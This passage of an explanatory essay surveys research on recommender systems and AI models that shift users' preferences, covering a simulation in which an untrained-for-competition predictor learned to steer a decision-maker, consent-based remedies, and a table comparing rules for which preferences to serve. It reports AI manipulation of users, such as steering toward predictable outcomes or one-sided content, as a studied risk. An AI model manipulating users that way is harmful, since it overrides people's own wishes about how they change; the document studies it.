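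The evidence so far comes from a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A model trained without competition became more accurate about the actions it steered the decision-maker toward but less accurate about actions in general, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With competition, both overall accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept rising. Competition between two slightly different predictions from the same model also removed manipulation the model had already learned, and did so faster than just taking away the reward for it. It is still unclear how well the guarantee holds when experts have different information, as they usually do in practice.

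For an assistant, the actions would be candidate outputs and the outcomes would be users' responses. Competing predictors would have no incentive to steer the assistant toward outputs that users respond to predictably. But the assistant's own goal would stay the same, and a planner that maximizes clicks over two sessions would use honest predictions to choose one-sided content more reliably. Hudson's proof also takes the decision-maker's preferences as given, so it does not protect people from outcomes that change what they want.

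### Asking people how they want to change

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that neither path-specific scoring nor a penalty on unnatural shifts accounts for whether users welcome a change in their preferences. People have preferences about their own preferences. Someone may enjoy a certain kind of film and wish they didn't, or dislike mushrooms and wish they liked them. A recommender that prevents people from acquiring tastes they want can keep them stuck with tastes they would like to change.

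People also care about how they change. They may be glad when a course or their own experience changes their tastes, but object when somebody else sets out to change their tastes without permission. Ashton and Franklin consider that lack of permission central to manipulation, and they argue that influence can be manipulative even when the person knows about it.

They suggest that a recommender could describe an item's likely effect and ask before showing it, much as film ratings warn viewers. It could also tell users what it has inferred about them, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and let them say whether this fits their wider preferences. They report no experiment testing these ideas. To give a useful warning, the recommender would have to predict how the item will change a particular person, which is the hardest part of the simulation method. Few users would want to answer such a question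 before every video, so standing instructions, such as "help me enjoy exercise" or "don't draw me further into celebrity news", are probably more practical.

Ashton and Franklin concede that a system might first change people's wishes about their own preferences and then get their sincere consent to everything else. They consider such wishes more stable than ordinary preferences, but don't know how easily a system could change them. A system could also get consent by asking leading questions.

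Standing instructions can conflict with later ones. Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. Both requests are hers, so a record of her preferences does not settle which one the assistant should follow.

### Which influence is legitimate

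In another example from the same paper, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once a nudge has energized her, she rates nudges at 100, including those she gets when tired. Her ratings are the same as Bob's, but many people who would want the system to leave Bob alone would want the trainer to nudge Diana.

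Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight rules for deciding which preferences a system should serve. Applied to Bob before his conversion and Diana on her couch, over a session of at least three steps, the rules lead to these choices:

| What the system serves | Bob and Diana | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences at each moment | Influences both | Rewards making people easier to please |
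| Final preferences | Influences both | Ignores what people wanted before |
| Initial preferences | Leaves both alone | Can lock in old preferences |
| Preferences they would have had without the system | Leaves both alone | Gives up on improving on the natural course |
| Preferences at each moment, with no influence allowed | Leaves both alone | May allow very little |
| Immediate response only | Leaves both alone | Allows influence that pays off at once |
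| One set of preferences that somebody judges correct | Depends on the judgment | Somebody has to make the judgment |
| Only what every set of preferences rates at least as high as doing nothing | Leaves both alone | May allow only inaction |

Every rule that protects Bob also leaves Diana on her couch, except the one that relies on somebody's judgment. A rule that considers only the ratings has to treat Bob and Diana the same way, because their ratings are identical. Some people would say that the trainer should respect Diana's wish to be left alone, but they would also need a reason beyond the ratings.

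Serving people's initial preferences can even require changing them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one would not make him happy. A system that serves this ambition urges him to become a poet, and he then hates being one.

One way to distinguish Bob's case from Diana's is by how the change comes about. Krueger and colleagues do not want to prevent changes that result from good arguments or evidence, which conspiracy theories usually lack. Teaching and honest persuasion pass this test. But a system can mislead people with carefully selected true statements, and a nudge to exercise contains little argument or evidence. Ashton and Franklin's test is whether the person permits the change. That would allow a trainer Diana had hired, but also a system Bob had asked to convert him.

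Farquhar and colleagues avoid ranking preferences, partly because they think it may be unethical for developers to decide which political views a system should encourage. Their method gives no credit for changing a delicate preference, whether through a sound argument or a trick. If developers treated an interest in mathematics as delicate, a tutoring system would get no credit for making a student enjoy the subject, even if the student's parents wanted it to. Deciding which preferences count as delicate is therefore a moral choice, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge.

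Carroll and colleagues (2024) designed the last rule in the table to allow some influence without judging which preferences are correct. It would permit a tutor if the student, both before and after the course, thought the lessons at least as good as having no tutor. In cases like Bob's and Diana's, it permits only inaction, which the researchers regard as a reason to reconsider whether to build the system at all. Their examples show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose wishes change, even without a general theory of how to do it.

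Diana could settle her own case by telling the trainer, when she has energy, to ignore her protests on days when she doesn't. But Alice gave her assistant the same kind of instruction, and the assistant still has to decide what to do when she asks for fast food.
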